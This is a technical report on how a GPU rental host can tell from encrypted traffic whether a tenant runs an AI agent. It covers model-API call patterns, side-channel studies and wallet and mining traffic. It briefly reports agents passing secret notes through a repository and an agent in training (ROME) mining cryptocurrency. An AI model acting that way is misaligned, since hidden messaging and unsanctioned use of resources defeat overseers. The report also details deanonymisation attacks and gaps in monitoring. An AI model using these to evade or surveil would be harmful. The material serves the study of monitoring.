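|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Inbound to port 22, 3 hours, 1 MB in, 4 MB out | Port and SSH's unencrypted version line | SSH | Who connected, and whether a person is typing |
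| 14:02 | Port 443, 3.1 GB in | DNS and server name: files.pythonhosted.org | PyPI's file store | Which packages |
| 14:06 | Port 443, 15.2 GB in | DNS and server name ending in hf.co | Hugging Face's file store | Model or dataset, and which |
| 14:19 | Port 853, 40 kB each way | Port and the address of a public resolver | Encrypted DNS | The names looked up |
| 14:20 | Port 443, 6 MB out, 0.9 MB in | Address in Anthropic's API range | Anthropic's API | Which model, and for what |
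| 14:31 | Port 443, 2 MB out, 0.3 MB in | Server name: openrouter.ai | OpenRouter | Whose model answered |
| 14:33 | Port 443, 0.3 MB in | Server name: cloudflare-ech.com | Some site on Cloudflare | Which site |
| 14:40 | Port 443, small uploads for 2 hours | Server name: api.wandb.ai | Weights & Biases | What the job is measuring |
| 16:45 | Port 443, 14.9 GB out | Server name: b-outputs.s3.amazonaws.com | Amazon S3 | Who owns the storage, and what went into it |
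| 16:50 | Port 443, 5 MB out, 1 MB in | Server name: api.example.net | Unidentified | Almost everything |

The two large downloads are easy to identify because the DNS lookup and the server name agree. At 14:19 something in the container starts using encrypted DNS, and the host's resolver log has no entries for later connections. The host can still identify most of them by the server name.

The host's monitor missed part of the opening message of the 14:20 connection and recorded no name, so the address range is the only evidence of which service the container contacted. The range is good evidence in this case, but for a call to OpenAI it would have told the host only that the container had contacted a large CDN.

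At 14:33 the host sees only the outer name, which shows that the destination is some site on Cloudflare. It could be a documentation page, a shop or a model reseller. The host can't tell which from the connection to OpenRouter two minutes earlier, because connections close in time may come from unrelated programs.

The upload at 16:45 has an informative name because Amazon lets customers put the name of their storage area, or bucket, in front of the domain. The name b-outputs suggests the tenant's own results, but anyone can choose such a name, and the host cannot look up the owner. The upload is about as large as the earlier Hugging Face download, which is consistent with either a model saved after training or a plain copy of the downloaded files.

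The last flow has a readable name that the host has never seen. The registry lists a small hosting firm as the holder of the IP address. The host can open the domain in a browser. If the home page advertises cheap access to language models, the service is almost certainly a reseller of that access. If the page is blank, the service could still be the tenant's own server, a customer's database or a private relay.

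Judging from the whole list, the tenant appears to have downloaded a model, trained it for two hours and saved the result. The calls to Anthropic and OpenRouter would show the same names whether they came from a script that grades the new model's answers, a person asking for help with an error, or an agent running the whole project.

### The service and its use

Most of the services in the baseline do more than one job. GitHub stores code, but programs can also use it to post comments, start automated jobs on GitHub's own machines, or publish files for others to download. Hugging Face both distributes models and runs them for customers. A tenant can use an experiment tracker to store files as well as measurements. So the host could correctly identify a service from DNS, the server name and the address, and still be wrong about what the container was doing there.

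Agents can exchange messages even through a package repository. In 2026, according to OpenAI and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026), agents in training left messages for one another in a repository they were allowed to use.

The volume and direction of traffic help narrow down what a container is doing with a service. 3.1 gigabytes arriving from PyPI are almost certainly packages. But 2 kilobytes sent to a repository could be a search, a login or a short message, and the host would record the same name for each.

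## Reading encrypted calls to model APIs

In the invented rental, tenant B's container sent 6 megabytes to Anthropic's API on one connection and received 0.9 megabytes. Those totals could come from one long conversation or several hundred unrelated questions. A packet capture can help the host tell which, because of how language models produce text and how agents call them.

### The shape of a streamed reply

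A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most services can stream the answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready. Each token travels in a small message with some fixed text around it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) points out that encryption adds only a constant to the length of each message.

If the fixed text and the encryption add 150 bytes to each message, and the model writes " The", " test" and " fails" (including the leading spaces), the host sees messages of 154, 155 and 156 bytes. It can't read the words, but it knows how long they are. Some services have instead sent the whole answer so far with every new token, so the host has to subtract each message's size from the next one's to find the new token's length. The host gets the most exact sizes from TLS records, the units in which TLS encrypts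 data, because each record has its length in an unencrypted header, even when one packet holds several records.

An agent adds a slower pattern on top of this. In one round of the loop, the container might send 44 kilobytes at 14:21:00. Nothing comes back for about a second while the service processes the request. Small messages then arrive for six seconds, and the connection goes quiet while the harness runs the command in the model's response. The next round begins at 14:21:27, when the container sends 50 kilobytes.

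The pause lasts as long as the tool runs, which could be a few milliseconds to list a folder or ten minutes for a large test suite. If the tool uses the network, the host may see a download from PyPI during the pause. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the pause falls in the middle of the reply instead.

A client can turn off streaming and request the complete answer in one piece, so that the host learns only its total size and roughly how long the model took. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, recommends this to users who worry about eavesdroppers.

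### From token lengths to topics

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), the first researchers to exploit token lengths, tried to recover the text itself. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, they showed that many sentences can fit the same lengths. Even if an eavesdropper knows that a sentence reads "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter noun and then a five-letter one, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete it. The researchers narrowed the choice by training language models to turn sequences of lengths back into sentences. One model predicted the first sentence of an answer, and another predicted each later sentence using the text recovered so far. The team also trained the models on sample answers from the assistant under attack, because assistants repeat stock phrases.

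The method accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and correctly identified the topic of 55%. It worked on both API and browser traffic, but it depended on the text being in English and the traffic being unpadded.

The timing of tokens can also reveal which model is answering, because models of different sizes and designs generate text at different speeds. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) identifies models from the intervals between tokens.

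McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, which is easier than reading the answers. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 models through their streaming APIs. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the replies. They held back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing, to check whether the classifiers had learned the topic or just the wording.

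For 13 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored 98% or more on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without flagging others. Sizes usually mattered more than timing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, one type of classifier scored 98.3% from sizes alone and 75.4% from timing alone.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well a classifier would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that it could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise caution about this projection. The leak is real, but the precision may be lower than projected. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half the target conversations rather than a fifth. A single false alarm among the roughly 2,300 unrelated test questions would be enough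 to cause that drop. Even if a test of that size produces no false alarms, the true rate could be about one in 800, which would mean a dozen false alarms for every target conversation.

### What the providers changed

Cloudflare responded to the 2024 attack by adding a random-length piece of text to each streamed token. After McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft says OpenAI puts the random text in a field called "obfuscation" and Mistral puts it in one called "p". Some other providers declined to make changes or never replied.

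Padding reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. On Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or judge that this is probably enough to make the attack impractical with current techniques. Grouping tokens is another defence, and some providers were already doing it, probably for efficiency. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six tokens at a time and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. In simulations, groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, though GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Sending fake messages between the real ones also helped somewhat, but it doubled or tripled the traffic.

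The tenant's software may be able to turn the padding off. According to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, in OpenAI's Java library documentation, the padding is on by default, but developers can disable it to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and the API. A developer who disables it in a rented container is trusting the host, perhaps without considering it.

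These defences are less effective against a host checking whether an agent is running than against an eavesdropper interested in the conversation. Padding a reply doesn't hide when the container made a call, how large its request was, or how long it waited before the next call.

### Telling one agent from another

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested whether encrypted traffic could show which agent someone was using. They chose 50 of the most popular GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT shared through OpenAI's store), including agents for drawing diagrams, searching scientific literature and running code. An automated browser sent each one up to 150 different prompts while tcpdump recorded the traffic, which gave 7,311 usable recordings.

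The AgentPrint system divides each recording into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice. A neural network learns which patterns of counts go with which agent. For example, an agent that generates an image sends a short description, goes quiet, and then causes a large transfer. The approach doesn't depend on the length of individual tokens, so padding and grouping should disrupt it less than they disrupt the earlier attacks.

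Zhang and colleagues measured success with the macro F1 score. For each agent, F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names that agent and what share of the agent's recordings it finds. Macro F1 is the average across all the agents, and a perfect score is 1. In the closed-world test, every recording came from one of the 50 known agents. In the open-world test, some recordings came from 166 other agents, and the classifier had to recognise those as unknown.

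| Traffic used | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Only the connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the browser's connections | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The small drop in the open-world test may understate the drop on a real network, where an eavesdropper would meet unfamiliar agents far more often. Unknown agents contributed only 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 from known ones, while OpenAI's store had more than 755,000 GPTs in October 2024.

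AgentPrint also classified what an agent was doing: contacting an outside service, analysing a document, making an image, sending the user to another site, or only writing text. It reports a macro F1 of 0.924 for this in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix. Either is high for five categories. The choice of recordings probably helped, because Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs with no special tools and discarded short text-only conversations, which are the hardest to tell apart.

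A bigger obstacle to using these results on a rented GPU is that the recordings show a browser talking to ChatGPT, and the agents' tools ran on OpenAI's servers or on services those servers called. In a container with its own harness, the tools run locally and there may be no browser. A host would have to record its own examples and train a new classifier.

### The 2026 benchmark

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied traffic closer to that of a harness calling a model. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models, 100 times each, for 60,000 interactions. They also ran teams of two to five agents on ten types of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and writing research reports, for a total of 2,838 runs according to the paper's summary. They then used a standard classifier to try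 to identify the model, the type of prompt or the team's task from packet sizes, directions and times.

The accuracy figures in the summary are higher than those in the detailed experiments:

| What the classifier had to identify | Choices | Chance | Summary | Detailed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Type of prompt | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

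The lower figures are safer to use because the paper explains how the experiments produced them. The classifier for the type of prompt was tested only on replies to prompts that were not in its training data. It most often confused writing code with solving mathematical problems, perhaps because both produce long, step-by-step answers.

The most useful clues to the model were bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Their number, size, length and spacing alone were enough to identify the model 94.2% of the time. The total volume of the reply was a poor guide, so a host with only flow records would lose most of the information.

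Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about packet sizes and data volumes, leaving only features such as timing, pauses and the order of events. The classifier still identified the team's task 54.0% of the time when the agents could all talk to one another, and 58.7% when a central planner coordinated them. This is one of the weaker results, but it matters most for recognising an agent's loop. It shows that the rhythm of calls and pauses carries information about the work, even if sizes carry more.

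These patterns depended on how the team was organised. When the researchers trained the classifier on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Accuracy fell less when the classifier saw only some of the agents' calls. From a single agent's calls, it identified the task 66.5% of the time with direct communication and 78% with a central planner. If a tenant spreads a team over several machines, the host of one machine could still have a fair chance of guessing the task, provided it already had a suitable classifier.

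### Known candidates and clean recordings

Both studies made classification easier than it would be for a host. Pouryousef and colleagues gave the classifier a fixed list of possible answers that covered every recording. Zhang and colleagues did the same except in their open-world test. A host doesn't know which of many harnesses, models and home-made scripts a tenant might be running, and recordings made a month ago may not match the current versions. In the benchmark, rewording the prompts was enough to cut accuracy at identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%.

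Both also assumed that the eavesdropper knows where each interaction starts and ends. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online. Pouryousef and colleagues split their recordings using logs of when each run started and stopped. But a container can run four agents at once, perhaps over a shared connection that mixes their requests. The eavesdropper would then have to separate the requests before classifying them, and mistakes in that step would make the classification unreliable.

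The benchmark's conditions were simplified in other ways. Despite the word "cloud" in the full title, the researchers ran the models themselves, and all the agents used one small model on the same machine. They recorded the traffic on that machine's loopback interface, so it had none of the delays and interruptions of a real internet connection.

Neither study tested whether a classifier can tell agents from ordinary GPU jobs. The classifiers were trained only to identify which agent or which task produced the traffic, so the benchmark's classifier would label even a training job's traffic as one of its ten agent tasks. A classifier could therefore score well in these studies and still be useless for detecting whether an agent is running. Measuring that would require recording agents, chat sites, batch jobs and training runs on rented machines and checking how often a classifier confuses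 them.

### How requests grow

A host without a classifier can still look at request sizes, which grow as the work goes on if the client resends the whole conversation with each call.

The following figures are calculated rather than measured. Suppose an agent's first request is 20 kB, and each turn adds 6 kB of model output and tool results. The request at turn *n* is then 20 + 6(*n* − 1) kB, or 314 kB at turn 50. The total sent over *n* turns is *n* times the average of the first and last requests, so 50 turns send 50 × (20 + 314) / 2 = 8,350 kB, or about 8.4 MB. The last two columns assume that the server keeps the history and the client sends only what is new.

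| Turn | Request, history resent | Total so far | Request, history on server | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 kB | 20 kB | 20 kB | 20 kB |
| 10 | 74 kB | 470 kB | 6 kB | 74 kB |
| 25 | 164 kB | 2,300 kB | 6 kB | 164 kB |
| 50 | 314 kB | 8,350 kB | 6 kB | 314 kB |

At this rate, the 6 megabytes that B's container sent to Anthropic would be about 42 turns of a single conversation, but they could also be 300 separate requests of 20 kB each. The flow record is the same in both cases, but a packet capture would show whether the requests grew steadily or stayed the same size.

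Real growth is less regular, since a one-line test result may add a few hundred bytes and a source file 30 kB. InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* still shows the staircase in measurements of real calls to OpenAI's models, with simulated tool results, for three coding tasks. Over ten turns, requests with the full history grew from 2 kB to 38 kB. When the server kept the history, requests stayed between 2 and 4 kB, and the total sent for an average task with GPT-5.4 fell from 176 kB to 32 kB.

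Server-side history is now common enough to make the staircase an unreliable sign. Early in 2026, Bolin described Codex as resending the whole conversation with each request. In April, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reported that Codex had moved most of its API traffic to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open for messages in both directions. The server keeps the earlier conversation in memory while the connection is open. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same arrangement for its models. InfoQ lists Claude Code among the agents that still use ordinary HTTP requests. If that remains so, a host would find a Claude Code session easier to recognise than a Codex session.

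The new mode leaves other traces. Open Responses, a published specification for such APIs, allows only one response at a time on each WebSocket, so clients have to open more connections to run responses in parallel. A host could therefore treat each connection as one sequence of requests and replies, which makes them much easier to untangle. InfoQ notes that OpenAI closes these connections after an hour. If the server has not stored the conversation elsewhere, the client has to resend the history to continue, and the host would see one unusually large request on a new connection.

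A provider may cache its processed version of a long prompt so that it can answer the next call sooner, but a client using ordinary HTTP still sends the prompt in full. The host sees a shorter wait before the reply, but request sizes still grow with each call. Compression would reduce this growth but not eliminate it. If a client compressed its requests to a quarter of their size, the fiftieth request in the example would be about 79 kB and the total about 2.1 MB.

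When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the harness or the server may replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. If the client resends its history, the host would see request sizes climb, drop sharply and start climbing again. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode*, a client that relies on server-side history can leave compaction to the server and keep sending only new items, so the requests look no different. The client can also ask for a compacted history and submit it as the start of a new chain, which would make that one request larger.

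An agent sends more data than it receives only in long conversations where the client resends the full history. In InfoQ's tests, the average task with GPT-5.4 sent 176 kilobytes and received 485, because each small piece of a streamed reply comes with extra text around it. When the server stored the history, the agent received more than ten times as much as it sent.

### Other programs that call models

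If requests grow in size, the host can infer at most that a program is continuing a conversation and resending it each time. Many programs besides agents do this. The table below is based on how such programs usually work, not on traffic recorded from rented machines.

| Program in the container | Request sizes | Gaps between calls | Does a model choose the actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that resends its history | Rising, with drops after compaction | As long as the tools take | Yes |
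| Agent with server-side history | Small and uneven | As long as the tools take | Yes |
| Script generating training examples | Similar throughout | Short, often many calls at once | No |
| Evaluation that grades another model's answers | Vary with the answers, no trend | Short and regular | No |
| Website where people chat with a model | Rising within each conversation | As long as people take to read and type | Usually not |
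| Fixed chain of steps, each adding to one prompt | Rising | As long as each step takes | No |

Batch data generation is the easiest of these to tell from a single agent. If a container makes 10,000 calls of about 3 kB each, twenty at a time, it's probably working through a list. But twenty agents with server-side history could also make many small calls at once. An evaluation may also consist of running an agent on a set of test problems, in which case the host would be right to suspect both an agent and a routine evaluation.

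A chat website is harder to distinguish from an agent, because each user's conversation grows from turn to turn and the site may resend the history exactly as a harness does. The best clue is the gap between a response and the next request. Someone who has just received a 400-word answer rarely replies within two seconds, while an agent that only had to read a file can do so repeatedly. This clue disappears when the site has many users, because their requests overlap and leave few gaps.

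The last program in the table is the hardest to distinguish from an agent. Such a script might download a report, ask a model to summarise it, run a fixed set of calculations, add the results to the prompt and ask for a conclusion. Although a programmer decided on every step in advance, the host would see growing requests, with pauses and downloads between calls, much as it would from an agent. Comparing runs can help, because a fixed script should repeat the same sequence for each report, whereas an agent's sequence tends to vary with what it finds. That comparison needs many runs, and it fails with an agent that does the same task every night.

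The most informative pattern that a host can get from model calls without reading them is probably a long series of requests, each larger than the last, with short, irregular gaps and other connections in between. This pattern suggests that software is feeding results back to a model, but it doesn't show who decides what happens next or whether a person is watching.

### Agents with no calls to see

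A search for API calls would miss an agent that runs its own model on the rented GPU, and it would flag a script that calls an API only to grade another model's answers.

If the container serves a model to a harness elsewhere, any staircase appears in the incoming requests instead. The container is then an inference server, and it looks like any other to the host.

### Malware that uses model APIs

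A host can learn little about a call's purpose from its destination, even when the call goes to a well-known AI company. Developers and researchers send requests to these companies, but two pieces of malware have done so too.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. When someone opened the email attachment containing it, LameHug sent prepared prompts through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model for writing code. The model returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents, which LameHug then ran. LameHug was written for Windows, so it would not run unchanged in a typical rented container, but the same technique would work there. The host would see a few short exchanges with Hugging Face, a site that most machine-learning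 jobs also contact.

LameHug is also a borderline case of an agent. A model wrote the commands and the program ran them, but the prompts were fixed in advance, so there was no open-ended loop in which the model saw each result and chose what to do next.

SesameOp, which Microsoft's incident responders described in November 2025, was a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder keep controlling a computer. It used OpenAI's Assistants API, which could store text for developers, but didn't need a model's answers. The intruders left encrypted commands in an account on the API, and the program collected them, ran them and put the results back there. OpenAI disabled the account and its key, and had already scheduled the API for retirement in August 2026, but other services that store customers' text could serve the same purpose.

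A program like this sends small requests at intervals to check for new commands. The requests would not grow as they do in a conversation, and a packet capture might show replies arriving whole instead of token by token. A host with only domain names and traffic totals would see none of this. It would record an encrypted connection to api.openai.com, as it would for a coding agent or a student asking about an error message.

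## Reading wallet, blockchain and mining traffic

A program can hold and spend cryptocurrency without a bank account, because anyone with the secret key to an account on a blockchain can spend from it. A *blockchain* is a public ledger that many computers keep copies of and add transactions to in batches called blocks. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adds a block about every 12 seconds. Each account has an *address*, a string of characters that identifies it. Anyone can look up the payments an address has made, but the ledger doesn't record who controls it. A *wallet* is the software that holds the key and signs transactions.

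If tenant B's container runs a wallet, the host can't read the wallet's requests, just as it can't read the calls to Anthropic. But the payments are recorded on a public ledger, so a host that worked out which address the container uses could read all of them.

### Four kinds of traffic

Most wallets read a blockchain and submit transactions by sending short encrypted requests to a server called an *RPC service*, rather than keeping their own copy of the ledger. The server name often identifies both the company and the blockchain. For example, sepolia.infura.io is Infura's service for Sepolia, an Ethereum test network where the coins are worthless. *Time Tells All* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how MetaMask, a popular Ethereum wallet, requests the latest block number from Infura every 20 seconds while it waits for a transaction to go through.

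A *full node* keeps a copy of the ledger, which it gets from other nodes, called its peers. A new Bitcoin node has to download hundreds of gigabytes to catch up, and then it continuously exchanges transactions and blocks with its peers.

In mining, computers on Bitcoin and some other blockchains compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and receives new coins. A miner working alone would rarely win, so most join a *pool*, which hands out work and shares the rewards.

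Software can also pay through an ordinary web API. In x402, the best-known system for this, the client requests something and the server replies with status code 402 ("Payment Required") and a price. The client signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request with it attached. A third party, the facilitator, then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. One aim in the x402 documentation is that clients shouldn't have to think about fees or RPC services. A container can therefore make hundreds of blockchain payments without connecting to the blockchain.

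| Traffic | Other end | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet using an RPC service | One or two known companies, usually port 443 | Small requests and replies, often at fixed intervals |
| Full node | Many peers around the world, by default on port 8333 for Bitcoin | A huge download, then steady traffic both ways |
| Miner in a pool | One pool server | One connection lasting days, with a few small messages a minute |
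| x402 payment | The service that the client is paying | An ordinary web request, made twice |

### From a status query to an address

Wang and colleagues' TRAP attack links an IP address to a ledger address using only packet sizes, packet times and the public ledger, all of which a host can get.

The attacker first has to find the query that a wallet repeatedly sends to the RPC service after submitting a transaction, to check whether a block containing the transaction has appeared. Ethereum's RPC services accept 44 types of request, but this one can be recognised by its size. MetaMask's query takes 193 or 194 bytes, and the reply is at least 1,061 bytes once a block has confirmed the transaction and much smaller before that. Only one other MetaMask request overlaps with it in size. A classifier told the two apart with 99.74% accuracy, using the query, the reply, and the four packets on either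 side of the pair.

The time of the large reply narrows down when the transaction was confirmed. MetaMask checks every 20 seconds, a round trip to the service takes up to about 0.4 seconds, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. The transaction should therefore be in one of the last (20 + 0.4) / 12 blocks, which rounds up to two. Wang and colleagues searched three to be safe, and found the right transaction there 99.69% of the time.

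In August 2024, three consecutive Ethereum blocks contained an average of about 459 transactions from 391 addresses. One of those addresses should be the wallet's, but the attacker can't tell which from a single observation. The attacker waits for the next transaction from the same IP address, makes a second list of addresses, and keeps only those on both lists.

Some addresses send transactions so often that they are on nearly every list, and the attacker discards these at the end. Wang and colleagues define a *normal user* as one with less than a 1% chance of making a transaction in a window of this length. For a 36-second window on Ethereum, that means less than about one transaction an hour. Of the addresses that sent anything that month, 99.97% were normal users. In calculations for three rounds, discarding the other 0.03% cut the expected false-positive rate from 97.66% to 1.47%.

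Suppose B's container makes three payments in an afternoon (the numbers are invented):

| Time of the confirming reply | Addresses in the last three blocks | Addresses on every list so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14:52:10 | 391 | 391 |
| 15:47:31 | 402 | 41 |
| 16:38:05 | 377 | 17 |

The host looks up the 17 remaining candidates and finds that 16 of them averaged more than one transaction an hour over the past month. The other one is very probably the container's.

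Three rounds are usually enough. In the worst case, each of the 390 other addresses on the first list is just under the threshold and has a 1% chance of being on any later list. About 390 × 0.01 = 3.9 of them would remain by chance after the second round, and 390 × 0.01² = 0.04 after the third. Most addresses are much less active than that.

In live tests with three transactions, TRAP singled out the correct address 95.33% of the time on Ethereum's main network and 96.80% of the time on its test network. The main-network figure comes from only 100 transactions, while the test-network figure comes from 1,099, sent by 90 simulated users in Sydney, Zurich and Nanjing whose timing copied that of real users. With four transactions, TRAP's success rate was 97.70% on Bitcoin's test network and 96.58% on the test network of Solana, a faster blockchain. Users transact more often on Solana, so the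 researchers raised the limit for a normal user there from 1% to 5%.

### TRAP in a rented container

A host is in a better position than most eavesdroppers because it can record traffic at the container's own network interface, which keeps tenants' traffic separate. Wang and colleagues warn that the attack fails for an outside observer when several people share a public IP address, because lists drawn from different people's transactions have no wallet in common. The same failure can still happen inside one container if the software uses a new address for every payment or runs several wallets at once.

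A bigger doubt is whether the attack would work on the software an agent uses. All nine wallets in the tests were consumer products, and for the live attacks the researchers automated the clicks that a person would make. An agent in a container is more likely to use a programming library, which may check the status at other intervals, in a different order, or not at all. Frequent checks would help the host. Taho, a wallet that checks every two seconds, had its transaction in the latest block 99.49% of the time. But the classifier learned to recognise the packets of particular wallets, so the host would have to retrain it on sample transactions made with the software the tenant probably uses. Since the tests, Electrum has also released new versions of its Bitcoin wallet and server software with countermeasures, and Sparrow has reduced the number of queries its wallet makes.

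Some evidence suggests that scripts are recognisable too. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Users behind Third-Party RPC Services* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues attacked a user who ran a Python script instead of a wallet. They looked for the moment when the script submitted a transaction, because hardly any other request is both large and followed by a short reply of nearly constant length.

The rest of that attack was active, because the attacker sent a transaction of their own, a beacon, through the same RPC service about 0.9 seconds after the submission. A monitoring computer connected to 25 Ethereum nodes recorded when each new transaction reached it. The user's transaction and the beacon should have spread through the network by similar routes, so the attacker looked for a transaction that had arrived about 0.9 seconds before the beacon. With a single transaction, this method was right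 95.40% of the time on a test network and 90.00% on the main network, though the main-network test had only 30 transactions. With about two transactions from the same user, accuracy rose to 98.70% and 96.60%.

Each beacon on the main network costs a fee, usually under two dollars, while TRAP is free. Timing probably matters more to a host than the fee. The active attack works only at the moment of the transaction, but a host could try TRAP weeks later, after a complaint, because the ledger keeps every transaction. The host would need stored packet sizes and times, as flow records would not be enough.

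With the wallet's address, the host could look up its balance, every payment it has made or received, and the other address in each payment. For example, the wallet might receive 50 dollars every Monday from one address and spend it on a data service. Or the address might be on a public list of scams, which would be a much better reason to contact the marketplace than any pattern of packets. The ledger wouldn't show who owns the address or whether a model decided on the payments. A marketplace that bans hosts from studying usage patterns would presumably ban looking up the address too.

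### Containers that run a full node

If the wallet uses a full node in the same container, its status queries go over the loopback interface and never cross the virtual cable, so TRAP cannot use them. The host sees the node's exchanges with its peers instead. Bitcoin nodes used to send these unencrypted, but P2P v2, a newer version of the protocol, encrypts them.

*Passive Traffic Analysis of Bitcoin P2P v2* (August 2026) tested what an observer can still learn by running Bitcoin nodes on a simulated network with other traffic in the background. A detector examined how each connection opened and the sizes and timing of its packets. It found all five Bitcoin connections among 632 and wrongly flagged one other, the only connection in the test that used obfs4, a tool for disguising traffic to the Tor anonymity network. Five is a very small sample. A detector that catches only 55% of Bitcoin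 connections would still find all five about one time in twenty.

The detector was much worse at recognising what the nodes were doing. One method caught 71.80% of the times a node relayed a transaction, but 292 of its detections, nearly half, were false alarms. The methods for spotting new blocks all found less than 14% of them.

Even perfect detection of transactions wouldn't reveal the tenant's payments directly, because a node passes on thousands of strangers' transactions along with its owner's. In principle, the host could look for a transaction that the node sent without first receiving it from a peer, but that would take a far more reliable detector than this one.

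### Mining

Miners and pools mostly communicate through a protocol called Stratum. The pool sends a job, the GPU works on it, and the miner sends back results that prove it did the work. Most pools now offer TLS encryption, so the host can't count on reading these messages.

In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted mining traffic for seven cryptocurrencies. About 40% of the packets were between 36 and 80 bytes long, and more than half were between 105 and 110 bytes, a range that covers less than 10% of normal packets. They recorded only about 17 packets a minute while mining Ethereum Classic, which people still mine with GPUs. At 100 bytes each, that's about 2.5 megabytes a day.

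The detector has two stages. A classifier first examines packets in groups of ten for the sizes and timing typical of mining. The system then connects to each suspicious server and sends the first message a new miner would send. A pool normally replies in Stratum's format, even if only with an error, and 147 of 149 known pool addresses did so.

The second stage was essential. On a campus network with 28,074 encrypted connections, 150 of them mining, the classifier's more sensitive setting found 132 of the mining connections. It also flagged 3.85% of the other 27,924, or about 1,075, so about eight in nine of its alerts were false. Probing the servers removed all the false alarms.

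A host could do the same, as long as the miner connects to the pool directly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a VPN, or software that pads or disguises its packets, could defeat the classifier. GPU use is another clue, because a miner keeps the GPU fully busy for days while hardly using the network. But some training jobs show the same pattern once their data is on the disk.

Mining is still weak evidence of an agent, because mining software sends the same messages whoever started it. People have mined on GPUs for years, and a host who follows Vast.ai's suggestion to mine on idle hardware will see the same traffic from their own container. Firewall alerts revealed that ROME, an agent Alibaba researchers were training, had also mined.

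### Proving, trading and paying for the rental

Producing *zero-knowledge proofs* is another common use of GPUs, and it comes much closer to what people imagine a self-funding agent would do. Such a proof can show that someone did a computation correctly, without others having to repeat it or see its private inputs. Some blockchains rely on these proofs to confirm large batches of transactions, and producing them takes heavy computation that suits GPUs. In some markets for this work, a program watches a blockchain for jobs, puts down a deposit from its own wallet to claim one, and earns a payment when it submits the proof. The host would see regular RPC calls, downloads, hours of GPU load and perhaps a few transactions per job. The program earns and spends money unattended, and it doesn't need a language model to do so.

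Trading bots are also hard to distinguish from agents by their traffic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, separates autonomous financial agents, in which a language model plans and makes transactions without approval for each one, from trading bots that follow fixed rules. The host can't see that difference from outside the program, because both read prices and submit transactions. If a container repeatedly calls a model API and submits a transaction a few seconds after the reply, that is somewhat better evidence that a model is involved in the trades. But a fixed script that buys whenever a model rates a headline as good news would produce the same pattern.

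A bot that trades every few minutes is also too active for TRAP to single out. In tests against busy users, Wang and colleagues were left with about 17 candidate addresses on average, and the right one was among them 99.60% of the time. More rounds should shorten the list, since even a busy address is inactive in some windows, but each round also adds a risk of misreading a reply and dropping the right address.

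A tenant who pays for the rental in cryptocurrency usually pays the marketplace from a wallet that could be on a phone, so the payment doesn't cross the host's network. On Akash, however, a provider can look up the tenant's address without analysing any traffic, because Akash records rentals on its own blockchain. In either case, the tenant may be using cryptocurrency because they don't have a bank card that the marketplace accepts.

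### Agents with wallets in 2026

Several companies have shown agents that can pay for things. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, built Steve, an agent that finds services and pays for them over x402 within limits set by its builder. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reported in February 2026 on a product that gives any agent a wallet with a per-session spending cap. Autonomys describes a Funding Agent that runs inside a confidential virtual machine, where no person can see the wallet's key. When its computing credits run low, the agent tops them up from the wallet.

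These are companies' accounts of their own products, but there's little reason to doubt that the payments work. It's less clear how much a model is involved in them, since a few lines of ordinary code could top up an account whenever the balance falls below ten dollars.

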